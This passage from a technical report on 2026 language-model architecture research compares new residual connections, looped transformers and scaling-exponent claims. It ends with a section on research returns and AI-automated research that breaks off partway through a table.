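The choice of quality measure probably affects the yearly factor too, though nobody has worked out by how much. Contributors to the speedrun optimize the same loss that decides the record. A recipe that lowers loss may not improve benchmark scores as much, as happened with GPT-NeoX at the largest budget. If the September team had judged its recipes by loss on a single text, its yearly factor might have been higher, and the comparison with the speedrun would have been more direct.

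## 2026: new residual connections and a re-test that disagrees

Nearly all the recipes described so far add each layer's output to a single running state, as the 2017 transformer did. In 2026, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI replaced this residual connection in their largest models, and groups that measured the replacements mostly found compute multipliers between 1.1 and 1.6. A team at Tencent tested its own versions of two of these replacements, and both made its models worse.

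### The fault in the running sum

As a formula, the residual connection for one token is

h_{l+1} = h_l + f_l(h_l)

Here h_l is the state before update l, and f_l is an attention or feed-forward layer with its normalization. Developers usually count one attention layer and one feed-forward layer as a single layer, so a 64-layer model makes 128 updates. The state is the sum of the token's initial vector and every update so far, each with a weight of 1.

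As the sum grows longer, each new update changes it by a smaller proportion. If all updates had the same length and pointed in unrelated directions, the length of the sum would grow with the square root of their number. The 16th update would be a quarter as long as the sum, and the 128th about 9% as long. Normalization rescales the sum before the next layer reads it but does not change these proportions. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) notes that Moonshot AI's researchers call this dilution. Early results are also hard to recover, because a late layer can only read the total.

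If dilution is a real problem, adding layers should help less in deep models. Wang, Lu and colleagues at ByteDance and Tsinghua University tested this in *Hierarchical Residuals* (2026) by training ordinary transformers of equal width, with 8 to 128 layers, on 30 billion tokens. The first three doublings of depth each removed 11 to 12% of the excess loss. The last, from 64 to 128 layers, removed only 8%, although it increased compute by at least as large a factor. The effect is modest and appears only beyond 64 layers.

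### Hyper-connections and DeepSeek's constraint

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Hyper-Connections*, a ByteDance paper, replaced the single state with several parallel streams, each as wide as the old one. With m streams as the rows of a matrix X, one update becomes

h_l = P_l X_l

X_{l+1} = R_l X_l + W_l f_l(h_l)

The m weights in P blend the streams into one input for the layer. The m weights in W set how much of the layer's output goes into each stream, and the m-by-m matrix R mixes the streams with one another. The network computes all these weights from the current state. The layer stays the same width, so using four streams adds little computation. *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's version adds under 1% to training operations. Having several streams lets the network keep an early result in one that later layers write little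 to.

The ByteDance team reported "significant performance improvements" for dense and mixture-of-experts language models, but its abstract gives no compute multiplier.

The weak point is R, because a signal passes through a new R at every update and the original design doesn't limit how much each R can stretch it. If each one lengthened the signal by 5%, 128 of them would lengthen it about 500-fold. *mHC* (Xie, Wei and colleagues at DeepSeek, 2025) reported that leaving R unconstrained causes severe training instability and limits how far the design can scale. An ordinary residual connection avoids the problem because it passes the old state on unchanged.

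DeepSeek's remedy is to require that R be doubly stochastic, meaning that no entry is negative and every row and column adds up to 1. For example, if R has the rows (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), it turns two streams a and b into 0.9a + 0.1b and 0.1a + 0.9b. Each new stream is a weighted average of the old ones because the rows add up to 1, and the total is still a + b because the columns add up to 1. *cmHC* (2026) explains that such a matrix cannot increase the magnitude of any signal, so a long chain of them cannot either.

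The network's raw numbers do not satisfy these rules, so DeepSeek converts them with the Sinkhorn–Knopp algorithm. It first takes the exponential of every entry, which makes them all positive, and then repeatedly divides rows and columns by their sums until each row and column adds up to nearly 1. DeepSeek adopted the overall method, called manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC), for the models described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

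Yang and Gao (2026), in *mHC-lite*, found two flaws in this procedure. It runs for a limited number of rounds, so its matrices are only approximately doubly stochastic, and the errors can build up through a deep network. It is also slow without specially written GPU code. They instead used a theorem that every doubly stochastic matrix is a weighted average of permutation matrices, which reorder the streams. Four streams have 24 such matrices, and a weighted average of them is exactly doubly stochastic and needs only ordinary operations. Their version matched or beat DeepSeek's, trained faster with simple code, and removed instabilities they had still seen in mHC.

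The mixing may not be needed. *On the Design of Hyper-Connections* (2026) cites work in which models without it largely kept their quality. *GHC* (2026) uses the name Identity Hyper-Connections for this simplified design, which fixes R so that each stream passes on unchanged. If the finding holds up, most of the gain comes from the learned reading and writing, and developers could leave out the mixing instead of constraining it.

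### Attention Residuals

Moonshot AI's Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Residuals*, kept a single width but gave each layer direct access to earlier results. The input to a layer is a weighted average of the token's initial vector v_0 and all earlier updates v_1, v_2 and so on:

h_l = Σ_i α_{l,i} v_i

α_{l,i} = exp(q_l · norm(v_i)) / Σ_j exp(q_l · norm(v_j))

Each layer has its own learned vector q_l. The weights add up to 1, so the input does not keep growing with depth. The function "norm" brings every earlier update to a standard size before the comparison, so an update does not get more weight just because it is large. The weights also differ from token to token, because the updates do. According to Sebastian Raschka's explanation of the method, the q vectors start at zero, so at first all earlier results count equally. The method does not change ordinary attention between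 tokens.

The full version must store every update, which means 57 vectors per token in a 28-layer model. The cheaper version, Block AttnRes, adds up the updates within each group of layers in the usual way and stores one sum per group. According to *Depth Memory* (2026), each layer then selects from the initial vector, the sums of the finished groups and the partial sum of its own group. There are typically about eight groups.

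Qin's group compares hyper-connections to a recurrent network that runs up through the layers instead of along the text, and Attention Residuals to a transformer.

Moonshot AI reports a compute multiplier of 1.25 for the block version, according to a reader's published notes on *Attention Residuals*. The company used the method in Kimi K3, released in 2026. Qin's group describes both K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the larger V4 model, as evidence that the new connections work at the scale of a trillion parameters. The two models show that the designs can train stably at that size and that two developers expected enough benefit to risk a very expensive run, but they don't show how large the benefit was.

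### A matched comparison

In October 2026, Qin's group, at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Chinese company Xiaohongshu, compared the designs. It trained mixture-of-experts models at four sizes, from 2.2 to 17.4 billion total parameters and from 15 to 28 layers. At each size it used the same layout, training text and learning rate for every design. It then fitted a scaling law with a loss floor of 0.72 and calculated compute multipliers over the ordinary design.

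| Residual connection | Lower loss at the largest size | Compute multiplier, average of four sizes | Extra operations | Memory traffic, relative to an ordinary residual connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mHC, four streams | 1.6% | 1.30 | 0.7% | 11 |
| Block Attention Residuals | 1.8% | 1.35 | 0.1% | 1.8 |
| Multi-Stream Attention Residuals | 2.7% | 1.58 | 0.5% | 7 |

The choice of floor matters less here than in the worked example at the start of this report. The group fitted the exponent to its own baseline using that floor, so the curve follows the measured losses whichever floor the group chose.

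The last row is the group's own design. It turns each stored update into four versions, one unchanged and three blended with the same update for up to 3, 7 or 11 preceding tokens. Each version gets its own attention over the layers, and the network combines the four results. The blending is a convolution, like the one that Primer added to attention in 2021, and it seems to account for most of the extra gain. In a test with 10 billion parameters, Attention Residuals reached a loss of 1.867, the full multi-stream design 1.847, and the multi-stream design without convolutions 1.862. Part of the 1.58 may therefore come from mixing neighbouring tokens, which is separate from the running sum. The group's ablations do not include a baseline with the same convolutions, which would have shown whether it does.

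The savings from the two designs overlap. In the same test, mHC alone lowered the loss by 0.027 nats and Attention Residuals alone by 0.031, but using both lowered it by 0.037, far less than the sum of 0.058. A developer who already uses one would gain little by adding the other.

### Tests by other groups

Wang's team at ByteDance and Tsinghua designed Hierarchical Residuals to get the benefit of a wider state without adding components to every layer. The design groups ordinary layers and, between groups, carries a state twice as wide as the one inside them. A learned projection reads from the wide state at the start of each group, another writes back to it at the end, and a normalization step then rescales it. The team trained dense models of 70 to 626 million parameters and found a compute multiplier of 1.30 at a loss of 3.00.

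One control was an ordinary transformer with only a normalization step added to the running state between groups. It had a lower loss than the ordinary transformer at all five sizes. Using the team's loss floor of 2.10 and an exponent of about 0.18, which fits its baseline, the control's compute saving is 1.1 to 1.2 times for all but the smallest model. The simplest fix, keeping the running state from growing, therefore seems to deliver around half of the gain.

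*Hierarchical Residuals* also trained mHC and Block Attention Residuals at three sizes. The multipliers in this table are calculated from its published validation losses and operation counts, using the same floor and exponent.

| Parameters in the ordinary model | mHC | Block Attention Residuals | Hierarchical Residuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 138 million | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 245 million | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
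| 404 million | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.4 |

These are rough figures from single runs, but all are above 1. They cover dense models with 12 to 20 layers, far smaller than those of Qin's group, yet the range is similar. The ranking differs, with Attention Residuals slightly ahead of mHC in one study and clearly behind it in the other, so it is unclear from these data which is better.

The team also timed the designs with optimized code. Hierarchical Residuals and Attention Residuals processed 92 to 95% as many tokens per second as an ordinary transformer, while mHC processed only 86 to 88% as many because it moves much more data in and out of memory. If the larger models of Qin's group slowed down by the same amount, mHC would cut chip time by a factor of about 1.1 and Attention Residuals by about 1.3. Large models may slow down less, since more of their time goes to the layers themselves.

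The closest to a neutral replication comes from the Russian company Yandex, which had no residual design of its own to promote. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that Block Attention Residuals lowered the loss by about 0.017 nats in test models of 5 to 15 billion parameters. That is a little over half of the 0.030 that Qin's group measured at 18 billion parameters, though on different text. Scores rose by about 3 points on a hard knowledge test and by 4.9 on school mathematics problems. Yandex then used the method in its 80-billion-parameter model.

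In a separate test with 2 trillion tokens per run, the company first changed its training text, then switched to a new architecture that included Attention Residuals and a new linear attention. The new text raised the average benchmark score from 63.0 to 67.0, and the new architecture then raised it to 68.6.

There is weaker evidence that this kind of gain depends on scale. Kramer (2026), in *Review Residuals*, multiplied each update by a learned gate that depends on both the state and the update. The gate gave no clear benefit up to 320 million parameters, but it lowered the loss by 0.011 nats at 590 million and by 0.016 at one billion, compared with ordinary models widened to the same parameter count. All the models trained on short children's stories with a fixed number of tokens. The billion-parameter models finished with a higher loss than the 590-million ones, with or without the gate,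 so the largest runs were not working well. The growing gap may reflect how the two designs cope with poor training conditions.

### The Tencent re-test

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, repeated the 2021 Google re-test of published modifications with newer ideas and larger models. They tested 19 changes (the paper's count of 20 includes the baseline). They trained each in a 24-layer dense model with 1.2 billion parameters on 23 billion tokens, which took about 1.7 × 10^20 FLOP per run. Every run used the same optimizer settings, with no tuning for individual changes.

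The main measure was the average score on 12 benchmarks. The team trained the baseline with three random seeds to see how much this average varies by chance, and treated the standard deviation of 0.21 points as its noise floor. If someone tests 19 useless changes and accepts any result with less than a 5% probability of arising by chance, there is a 62% chance that at least one will look like an improvement. The team therefore applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by 19.

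Six changes scored more than two standard deviations above the baseline, and six scored more than two below. Two of the improvements, Softpick and HybridNorm, passed the correction. Softpick subtracts a small constant from each attention weight and sets negative results to zero, so a token ignores others with below-average weights. HybridNorm normalizes before each attention layer but after each feed-forward layer. The team then trained 13 of the configurations at 3 billion parameters.

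| Change | Points above or below the baseline, 1.2 billion parameters | Points above or below the baseline, 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Softpick | +0.9 | +1.0 |
| HybridNorm | +0.7 | training failed |
| Normalized queries and keys | +0.5 | +1.4 |
| Squared ReLU | +0.5 | +0.9 |
| Hyper-connections, simplified | −2.0 | training failed |
| Attention Residuals | −6.1 | −6.7 |
| Sigmoid attention | −16.1 | −18.0 |

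HybridNorm's training collapsed at 3 billion parameters with all three random seeds, each time between steps 2,800 and 3,500. That leaves Softpick as the only clear success out of 19, and its result is less secure than it looks. Comparing its three runs directly with the three baseline runs gives a p-value of 0.0053, which becomes 0.10 when multiplied by 19 and would not pass the correction. Softpick passes only when the team treats the standard deviation estimated from three baseline runs as exact.

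However, the results at 3 billion parameters are more favourable than the paper's title suggests. The team took seven changes that had beaten the baseline at the smaller size and trained them to completion. All seven beat the baseline again, by 0.9 to 1.7 points. Either the gains grew with scale or the only baseline run at 3 billion parameters happened to score low, and a second baseline run could have shown which.

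### Why the results conflict

The two new kinds of residual connection lowered the loss in tests by Wang's team and Qin's group, and Attention Residuals also lowered it at Yandex. But at Tencent, the simplified hyper-connections reduced benchmark scores by 2 points, and Attention Residuals reduced them by 6.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that the benefits may need a larger scale. They say the gains from hyper-connections came from a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters and about 60 layers. But Zhu and colleagues also reported gains on dense models. Wang's team found that plain hyper-connections lowered the validation loss of a 12-layer dense model with 138 million parameters from 3.194 to 3.165 with two streams and to 3.153 with four. Attention Residuals also helped that model. So neither a depth of 24 layers nor the lack of a mixture of experts can explain why both designs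 failed.

Lack of tuning is not a sufficient explanation either, because Qin's group also used one learning rate per model size for all its designs, and Yandex measured the gain from its new architecture with its old training settings. Tencent's particular settings may still suit the new connections badly.

The simplest explanation for the hyper-connections result is that Tencent tested a different method. Its code did not give the residual step access to a layer's input, so the team built a stand-in with two paths. One is an ordinary residual connection, and the other keeps a moving average of past outputs and adds a share of it to the result. The stand-in lacks both the learned blend of streams that each layer reads and the mixing between streams. The mixing may be dispensable, but the reading and writing are the core of the method. The test therefore provides little evidence about hyper-connections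 and none about mHC, which the team did not test.

The failure of Attention Residuals is harder to explain, and no other group saw anything like it. The loss ended 0.33 nats above the baseline. In the tests by Wang's team, ordinary models needed about ten times the compute to lower their loss by that much, so the change was about as harmful as cutting the training compute by 90%.

The Tencent team says it checked its code line by line against the original paper and rules out a coding error. But the method it describes differs from the version that Qin's group and *Dual Attention Residuals* (2026) give. Tencent divides each score by about 45, the square root of the vector's dimension, and starts the q vectors at small random values instead of zero. Both changes probably keep the weights close to equal for longer, but that should do little harm. When the weights are exactly equal, the average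 points in the same direction as the ordinary sum, so after normalization the next layer gets the same input as in an ordinary transformer.

A more suspicious difference is that Tencent describes the method as replacing the residual connection after attention, while the original replaces it for every update. If the feed-forward layers kept ordinary residual connections, they would add full-sized updates to an average much smaller than the usual sum, and the latest update could outweigh the rest. Nobody has tested this explanation. Until someone runs Tencent's code with the published formula, Tencent's result is better evidence that Attention Residuals are easy to implement incorrectly than that they do not work.

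The groups also had different incentives. Inventors benefit from large multipliers and seldom publish failures, so the 1.58 that Qin's group reports for its own design is less reliable than its figures for mHC and Attention Residuals, competing designs it had no reason to favor. Its figure of 1.35 for Attention Residuals is higher than Moonshot AI's own 1.25, although Gundlach's group had found that savings usually look smaller when other researchers measure them. The Tencent team had no design to defend, but it had to implement 19 methods in one codebase and had less reason than an inventor to get each one working.

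### How small a saving each test can detect

Qin's group and Wang's team estimated compute at equal loss, while Zhao and colleagues compared benchmark scores at equal compute. A saving can show up in one measure and not the other. Wang's team trained nine residual variants at 138 million parameters, and all nine had a lower loss than the baseline, but five had a lower average benchmark score. These score differences were about a point or less, and the team did not measure how much its scores vary by chance.

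Tencent's results give a stronger reason not to rely on loss. A model with sigmoid attention, which scores each token separately instead of sharing out a fixed total of attention, had a loss only 2.4% above the baseline but scored 16 points lower. It almost completely lost the ability to complete a passage with a word that depends on the earlier story. Yandex found that ranking training runs by loss on held-out training text agreed with the benchmarks only 42% of the time, compared with 87 to 94% for text chosen to resemble the benchmarks. Qin's group calculated its multipliers from training loss, so they could be misleading too, although the group's benchmark scores also rose. At 28 billion parameters, the average over 12 benchmarks was 44.6 for the ordinary design, 47.4 for mHC and 49.4 for Attention Residuals.

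The Tencent test has a different limitation. It can hardly detect a saving of the size its opponents report. When Tencent scaled its baseline from 1.2 to 3 billion parameters on the same number of tokens, compute rose about 2.5 times and the average benchmark score rose by 1.6 points. At that rate, a true compute multiplier of 1.3 would add about 0.5 points. To pass the Bonferroni correction, a single run had to score about 0.6 points above the baseline, which corresponds to a multiplier of roughly 1.4. Most of the changes that the paper counts as failing to transfer could therefore have saved 10 or 20% of compute without the test detecting it. The conversion from points to compute is rough, because the larger baseline is a single run and put all its extra compute into parameters.

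For estimating typical savings, Tencent's list is still the better starting point because it includes changes that did not work. The median of its 19 results was 0.2 points above the baseline, about one standard deviation, which corresponds to a multiplier of roughly 1.1. The team chose which changes to include, so the list is not a random sample, and two of the worst results come from versions that may not represent the published methods. The studies of new residual connections cover only a handful of designs, most already prominent enough for others to copy. Their multipliers of around 1.3 show what a successful architecture change saved in 2026, and the average published idea saved less.

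## 2026: designs reported to change the scaling exponent

A design with a constant saving gives developers a one-time gain, while a design with a higher scaling exponent saves more as the compute budget grows. The switch from LSTMs to transformers seems to have raised the exponent. In 2026, two groups reported much smaller exponent gains within the transformer family, one by adding layers partway through training and the other by running some layers twice. Two other groups found that repeating layers does not save compute.

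### The argument that exponents are fixed

Chen and colleagues, at New York University and the company Q Labs, set out to challenge many researchers' assumption that architecture changes only the constant in a scaling law, not the exponent. They cite two earlier works as sources for that assumption, *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) by Joel Hestness and colleagues, and *Data Scaling Laws in NMT* (2022), a study of machine translation by Yamini Bansal and colleagues.

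Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, a position paper from MIT, give a theoretical reason for the assumption. They write the loss of a large, well-trained transformer as

L = L₀ + c_D/D^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ

where L₀ is the loss floor, D is the number of training tokens, m is the width of the vectors and ℓ is the number of layers. Each penalty has its own cause. Learning slows in a predictable way as the model's predictions become more confident, which gives the cube root. A model stores more features than its vectors have dimensions, and the interference between them falls in proportion to width. Layers make many similar small corrections whose errors average out, so the third penalty falls in proportion to depth.

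A transformer of width m and depth ℓ has about 12m²ℓ parameters (N). The best ratio of width to depth is constant, so the loss penalties for limited width and depth both shrink as N^(−1/3). Training compute C is 6ND, where D is the number of training tokens. At the best split, N and D each grow as the square root of C, so the excess loss falls as C^(−1/6). A new design can change the three coefficients but not the compute exponent of 1/6 (0.167).

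The formula fits the published losses of three model families. When Liu and Gore fitted the exponent for training time instead of fixing it, they got values between 0.31 and 0.37 for four models from one family, Pythia. They acknowledge that the Pythia models cover too few sizes to determine the width and depth terms. All three families are ordinary dense transformers, so the fits support the formula only for that design. Liu and Gore predict that mixtures of experts, looped transformers and Attention Residuals will change only the coefficients, but they did not test this.

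Outside language modeling, *Coupled Scaling* (2026) cites work by Ngo and Ravanbakhsh on neural networks that predict the forces between atoms. Building the symmetries of the problem into those networks changed the scaling exponents for parameters, data and compute.

### Prelude, core and coda

Chen and colleagues divided a transformer's layers into three roughly equal parts: the prelude, the core and the coda. An eight-layer model has two layers in the prelude, three in the core and three in the coda. The group then made three changes to this layout, separately and together.

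The first is the boundary operator, a small step between the parts:

h ← Norm(h) + αe

Here h is the running state, e is the output of the prelude and α is a fixed weight. The normalization counters the dilution of late updates, and adding e gives later layers a fresh copy of the processed input. The operator adds no parameters and almost no operations. It resembles the control in the ByteDance and Tsinghua study of residual connections, where a normalization step between groups of layers reduced training compute by a factor of 1.1 to 1.2.

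The second is to run the core more than once. If every pass uses the same weights, the model is a looped transformer, which gains depth without adding parameters. If each pass has its own weights, the model is a deeper transformer with the boundary operator.

The third is to grow the model during training. The model starts with two passes through its core and switches to four between half and four fifths of the way through training. A looped model reuses its core two more times. An untied model, in which each pass has its own weights, copies the trained core layers and trains the copies separately. Networks tend to learn simple patterns first, so a shallower model that uses less compute may be enough for early training.

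The group tuned each design separately. It searched for good settings at eight layers, found the best number of tokens per parameter (5 for the plain transformer and 6 to 8 for the others) and fitted a rule for lowering the learning rate as models grow. It then trained seven or eight sizes of each design on fresh web text. The table gives compute multipliers over the plain transformer. The figures for shared weights, except the 1.36, are calculated from the group's published ratios.

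| Design | At 10^18 FLOP | At 10^20 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Deeper plain transformer | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| Boundary operator only | 1.12 | 1.25 |
| Core run twice, shared weights | 1.10 | 1.26 |
| Core run twice, separate weights | 1.19 | 1.34 |
| Growth from two to four passes, shared weights | 1.12 | 1.36 |
| Growth from two to four passes, separate weights | 1.30 | 1.55 |

The deeper plain transformer has the same multiplier in both columns, as a constant saving would produce, while the other multipliers rise. The group interpolated them from the measured losses, so the rise does not depend on a guess about the loss floor. The rise is also larger than the few percent of compute that random variation between runs can explain, although there is only one run at each size.

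Running the core twice with shared weights saves about as much compute as the boundary operator alone, so looping by itself contributes nothing here. Separate weights do better by a steady 6 to 8%. The exponent gains come from the operator and from growth. Part of the 1.55 reflects the shape of the baseline, since a deeper plain transformer is already 1.08 times more efficient. Compared with that deeper transformer, growth with separate weights saves a factor of about 1.44.

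### Whether depth explains the gain

Chen's group attributes both effects to ordinary training wasting some of a model's depth, partly through dilution. If the wasted share grows with model size, removing the waste saves more compute in larger models.

To test this, the group read out a prediction from the running state after every layer and recorded the first layer where it came close to the final prediction. At 10^20 FLOP, this was layer 20 in a plain transformer, layer 24 in a model with the boundary operator and the same number of layers, and layer 36 in a grown model. In a second test, the group kept depth at 11 layers and increased only the models' width. The operator still helped, but its advantage no longer grew with scale.

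The second test is good evidence that the exponent gain depends on depth. The first test is weaker evidence, because adding only the boundary operator to a plain transformer barely changed its effective depth, yet its multiplier still rose to 1.25.

All the main runs used the Muon optimizer, and the group found that Muon's lead over Adam shrinks when models get deeper as well as wider. The plain transformer may therefore scale worse with Muon than with Adam, in which case some of the exponent gain comes from fixing a weakness that Muon introduced.

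### How slowly the advantage grows

The fitted exponents are 0.1113 for the plain transformer and 0.1168 for the untied grown model, a difference of 5%. Their ratio implies that the multiplier rises by about 12% with every tenfold increase in compute, so doubling it would take about a million times more compute. If budgets grow 4.1-fold a year, the historical rate for notable models, the multiplier rises by about 7% a year. That is well below the lower of the two rates for new recipes, the 24% a year measured in the September 2026 experiment.

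The measured multipliers rise a little more slowly than the fitted laws imply. They grow from 1.30 to 1.55 over a hundredfold increase in compute, or about 9% per tenfold. At that rate, the multiplier would be about 2.4 at 10^25 FLOP, compared with the group's projection of 2.7.

The group tested its scaling law with one larger run, which used a filtered version of the same web text and eight times the compute of the largest run in the fit. The model grew from 5 billion parameters and 35 layers to 7.4 billion and 53 over 1.23 × 10^21 FLOP of training. Its loss was 0.03 nats below the forecast, and its CORE score of 0.387 was close to the predicted 0.384. Its multiplier, calculated from the fitted laws, was 1.8.

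This run confirms only half of the comparison, because the group did not train a plain transformer at that scale. A multiplier of 1.8 means an excess loss about 6% lower, or 0.06 nats per nat of excess loss, so a forecast error of 0.03 nats is large by comparison. If the plain transformer also beat its forecast, the true multiplier at this scale could be well below 1.8.

The roughly 20-fold saving over GPT-3 is even weaker evidence about the design. According to the group's benchmark forecasts, a plain transformer trained on the same text would need 2.5 to 3.5 times the grown model's compute to match the various GPT-3 models, so it would itself need 5 to 8 times less compute than GPT-3. Part of that saving comes from filtering the text, since the grown model would need 1.5 to 1.6 times more compute to reach the same scores on unfiltered text.

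### Looping in dense models

Two other studies tested looping in dense models and support the finding that sharing weights alone does not save compute. For *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026) trained 116 models, all running 20 layers per token. Some had 20 separate layers, and others repeated a shared block two, four or eight times. The looped models had higher loss at each of six compute budgets, by 0.03 to 0.06 nats with two passes and 0.09 to 0.12 with eight. A looped model with 410 million parameters and four passes did about as well as an ordinary model with 580 million, but took as much compute to train as an ordinary model with a billion.

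In a pair of runs at about 4 × 10^20 FLOP, twenty times the largest earlier budget, the model with four passes still had a loss 0.061 nats higher than the other model's. Loss falls more slowly as models grow, so closing a gap of the same size takes more and more compute.

Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Truncate or Not?*, ran almost 600 training runs with up to 16 passes and fitted a law for how many separate copies of the core a looped core is worth:

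g(T) = exp[1.11 × (1 − T^(−1.26))]

where T is the number of passes. Two passes are worth 1.9 copies and four are worth 2.5, and no number of passes is worth more than about 3. Since the compute spent on the core rises in proportion to T, the law favours no looping when developers are free to choose the model's size. Two passes come close. In a direct test, a looped model with 344 million parameters reached a loss of 2.36, compared with 2.37 for an ordinary model with 471 million, and used 8% more compute. Two passes therefore save memory, which matters when a model has to fit on a small device.

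Where the prelude's output is added back may explain why looped models lost in these studies but beat the plain transformer in the tests by Chen and colleagues. Earlier looped designs, including those of Schwethelm's group and Xiong's group, add it before each pass through the core but not before the coda. Chen's group adds it in both places. In its test on a billion tokens, the looped model had a loss of 3.270, compared with 3.277 for an equally deep plain transformer. Without the addition before the coda, the looped model's loss was 3.291, worse than the plain transformer's.

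*How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026), from a team that includes researchers who worked at Meta, also reports a saving. All its looped designs reached a given loss with fewer operations than predicted by a curve fitted to ordinary transformers, and modified versions did better than standard looping. The disagreement over dense models is therefore still open, and test results seem to depend on details of the design.

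### SMELT, a looped mixture of experts

A looped dense model uses fewer parameters to offset the computation of its extra passes, but a looped mixture-of-experts model can regain those parameters by adding experts. *SMELT* (2026), by a team at Tsinghua University and ByteDance, uses this approach to compare looped and ordinary models with nearly equal operations per token, total parameters and key–value cache.

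The team ran the middle half of the layers twice. In one of its smaller models, this raised the number of layers run from 12 to 18. To keep the number of operations the same, the team narrowed the vectors from 1,280 to 1,056 numbers. It raised the number of experts per layer from 192 to 288 to restore the lost parameters. Three or four passes did worse than two because they made the model too narrow. The router receives an updated state on the second pass, so it can choose different experts. In the sparsest models, only two or three of the eight experts it chose were the same in both passes.

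The team trained 16 pairs of models with up to 54 billion total parameters, and the looped model had the lower loss in every pair. The team then fitted a separate scaling law to each design, leaving out the densest models, and got exponents of 0.250 for the looped models and 0.237 for the ordinary ones. These are about twice those of Chen's group, but the studies used different text and loss floors, so comparisons between them mean little.

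| Training compute of the looped model (FLOP) | Compute saved | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 7 to 10% | 1.07 to 1.11 |
| 10^21 | 15 to 18% | 1.17 to 1.22 |
| 10^22 (extrapolated) | 20 to 24% | 1.24 to 1.31 |

The saving is more certain than its growth with training compute. For the sparsest models, the 95% interval for the saving is 4 to 14% at 10^20 FLOP and 8 to 25% at 10^21 FLOP, so the two intervals overlap. At 10^22 FLOP, the lower end of the interval is zero.

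The fitted laws also have different loss floors. The looped design's floor is 0.005 nats higher, a difference the team attributes to fitting noise. With a higher floor, the loss above it is smaller and appears to fall more steeply, which inflates the exponent. The exponents alone imply that the multiplier grows by 13% with every tenfold increase in compute, while the complete fitted laws give 9 to 10% between the first two rows of the table. Taken literally, the fitted laws imply that the looped design would eventually fall behind, because its higher floor would keep it from reaching the lowest losses. The team says that a prediction for 10^25 FLOP would need training runs at that scale.

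The extra pass seems to help more than expected from the loss. The looped models scored higher on MMLU in 29 of the 30 comparisons where the ordinary model was clearly above chance, and they also outscored ordinary models with the same loss. The gain in compute was largest on code, at about 20%.

### Looping when text is scarce

Looping has a different advantage when developers must train on the same text many times. Chen's group trained models on 100 million tokens repeated ten times. Larger models began to memorize the text, but extra passes through the same weights kept lowering the loss on new text. The best number of passes rose from between one and two at the smallest compute budget to almost seven at the largest. Looping matched the best loss of an unlooped model with 2.2 times less compute. But with 250 million tokens repeated four times, the best number of passes stayed near one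 or two, so the benefit appears only under heavy repetition.

*Loop Before You Leap* (2026) reports a similar pattern in small models trained on little text. On BLiMP, a grammar test, a looped model scored 76.2, while a 48-layer standard model that takes the same compute to run scored 70.8. But a 12-layer standard model scored 75.2. Most of the looped model's lead over the 48-layer model therefore comes from extra layers hurting the standard design, whose scores got worse while its training loss kept falling.

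### What a test at frontier scale would have to show

The missing experiment that needs the least compute is training a plain transformer to compare with the 7.4-billion-parameter model. The scaling laws fitted by Chen's group predict that it would need about 2.2 × 10^21 FLOP to reach the same loss. If it needed much less, the new design's advantage would already have stopped growing.

A frontier test would have to show that the multiplier keeps rising over several larger budgets. Liu and Gore treat their formula as exact only for large models, so a multiplier that rises in small models and levels off in large ones would be compatible with fixed exponents. At 10^25 FLOP, the multiplier would be about 2.7 if the exponents differ and about 1.8 if it stops growing beyond the measured range. Developers could detect the difference, which is 4 to 5% of the excess loss, but two runs at that size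 would take about 16,000 times the compute of the 7.4-billion-parameter run.

The plain transformer baseline would need to be tuned as carefully as the new design. When Chen's group kept each design's settings the same at all sizes, the plain transformer's results worsened most, which made the new designs look better than they were. Developers can't repeat wide searches over settings at 10^25 FLOP, so they would have to rely on tuning rules fitted on small models, and an error in the baseline's rule would look like a better exponent for the new design.

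The baseline should also resemble what large developers now train, a mixture of experts with mHC or Attention Residuals. Both connections address the same weakening of late layers as the boundary operator, so the savings are likely to overlap. A design that beats a plain dense transformer by a factor that grows with scale might beat a current model by only a constant factor, or not at all.

A test at 10^23 FLOP would use a hundredth of the compute, but the fitted laws predict a multiplier of only 2.2 there, compared with 1.8 if the multiplier has stopped growing. The losses under these two predictions differ by about 2% of the excess loss, which is under 0.02 nats because the excess loss is less than one nat. That is only a few times the variation between identical runs, so a single pair of models at that size might not settle the question.

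## Research effort per saving, and architecture search run by AI

Returns to research can diminish even while the yearly saving stays steady, if each year's saving takes more effort than the last. Economists have a standard model of this pattern, which forecasters now use to estimate what would happen if AI systems did the research themselves.

### The returns to research effort

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, use a law that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

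(1/A) · dA/dt = θ · A^(−β) · I^λ

A is efficiency, the inverse of the compute needed for a fixed level of performance. I is the research effort at a given moment, and θ is a constant. The left side is the growth rate of efficiency. The exponent β sets how much harder improvements become as efficiency rises. With β = 0.5, each doubling of efficiency lowers the growth rate by 29% if effort stays the same. The exponent λ sets how much extra effort speeds up efficiency growth. λ is usually below 1 because people working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work.

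The returns to research effort are r = λ/β. When effort and efficiency both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. If both triple every year, r is 1. If effort then stopped growing, and β and λ were both 1, efficiency would rise 2.1-fold in the first year, 1.5-fold in the second and 1.3-fold in the third.

If AI systems do the research, r = 1 becomes a threshold. On a fixed number of chips, doubling software efficiency lets a developer run twice as many AI researchers. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, Forethought, 2025) illustrates this with an example that starts with one AI researcher writing one paper a month and assumes that the first doubling of efficiency takes two papers. Each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the last in one case, and 1.5 times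 as many in the other.

| Doubling | AI researchers | Papers needed, r = 0.63 | Months, r = 0.63 | Papers needed, r = 1.7 | Months, r = 1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
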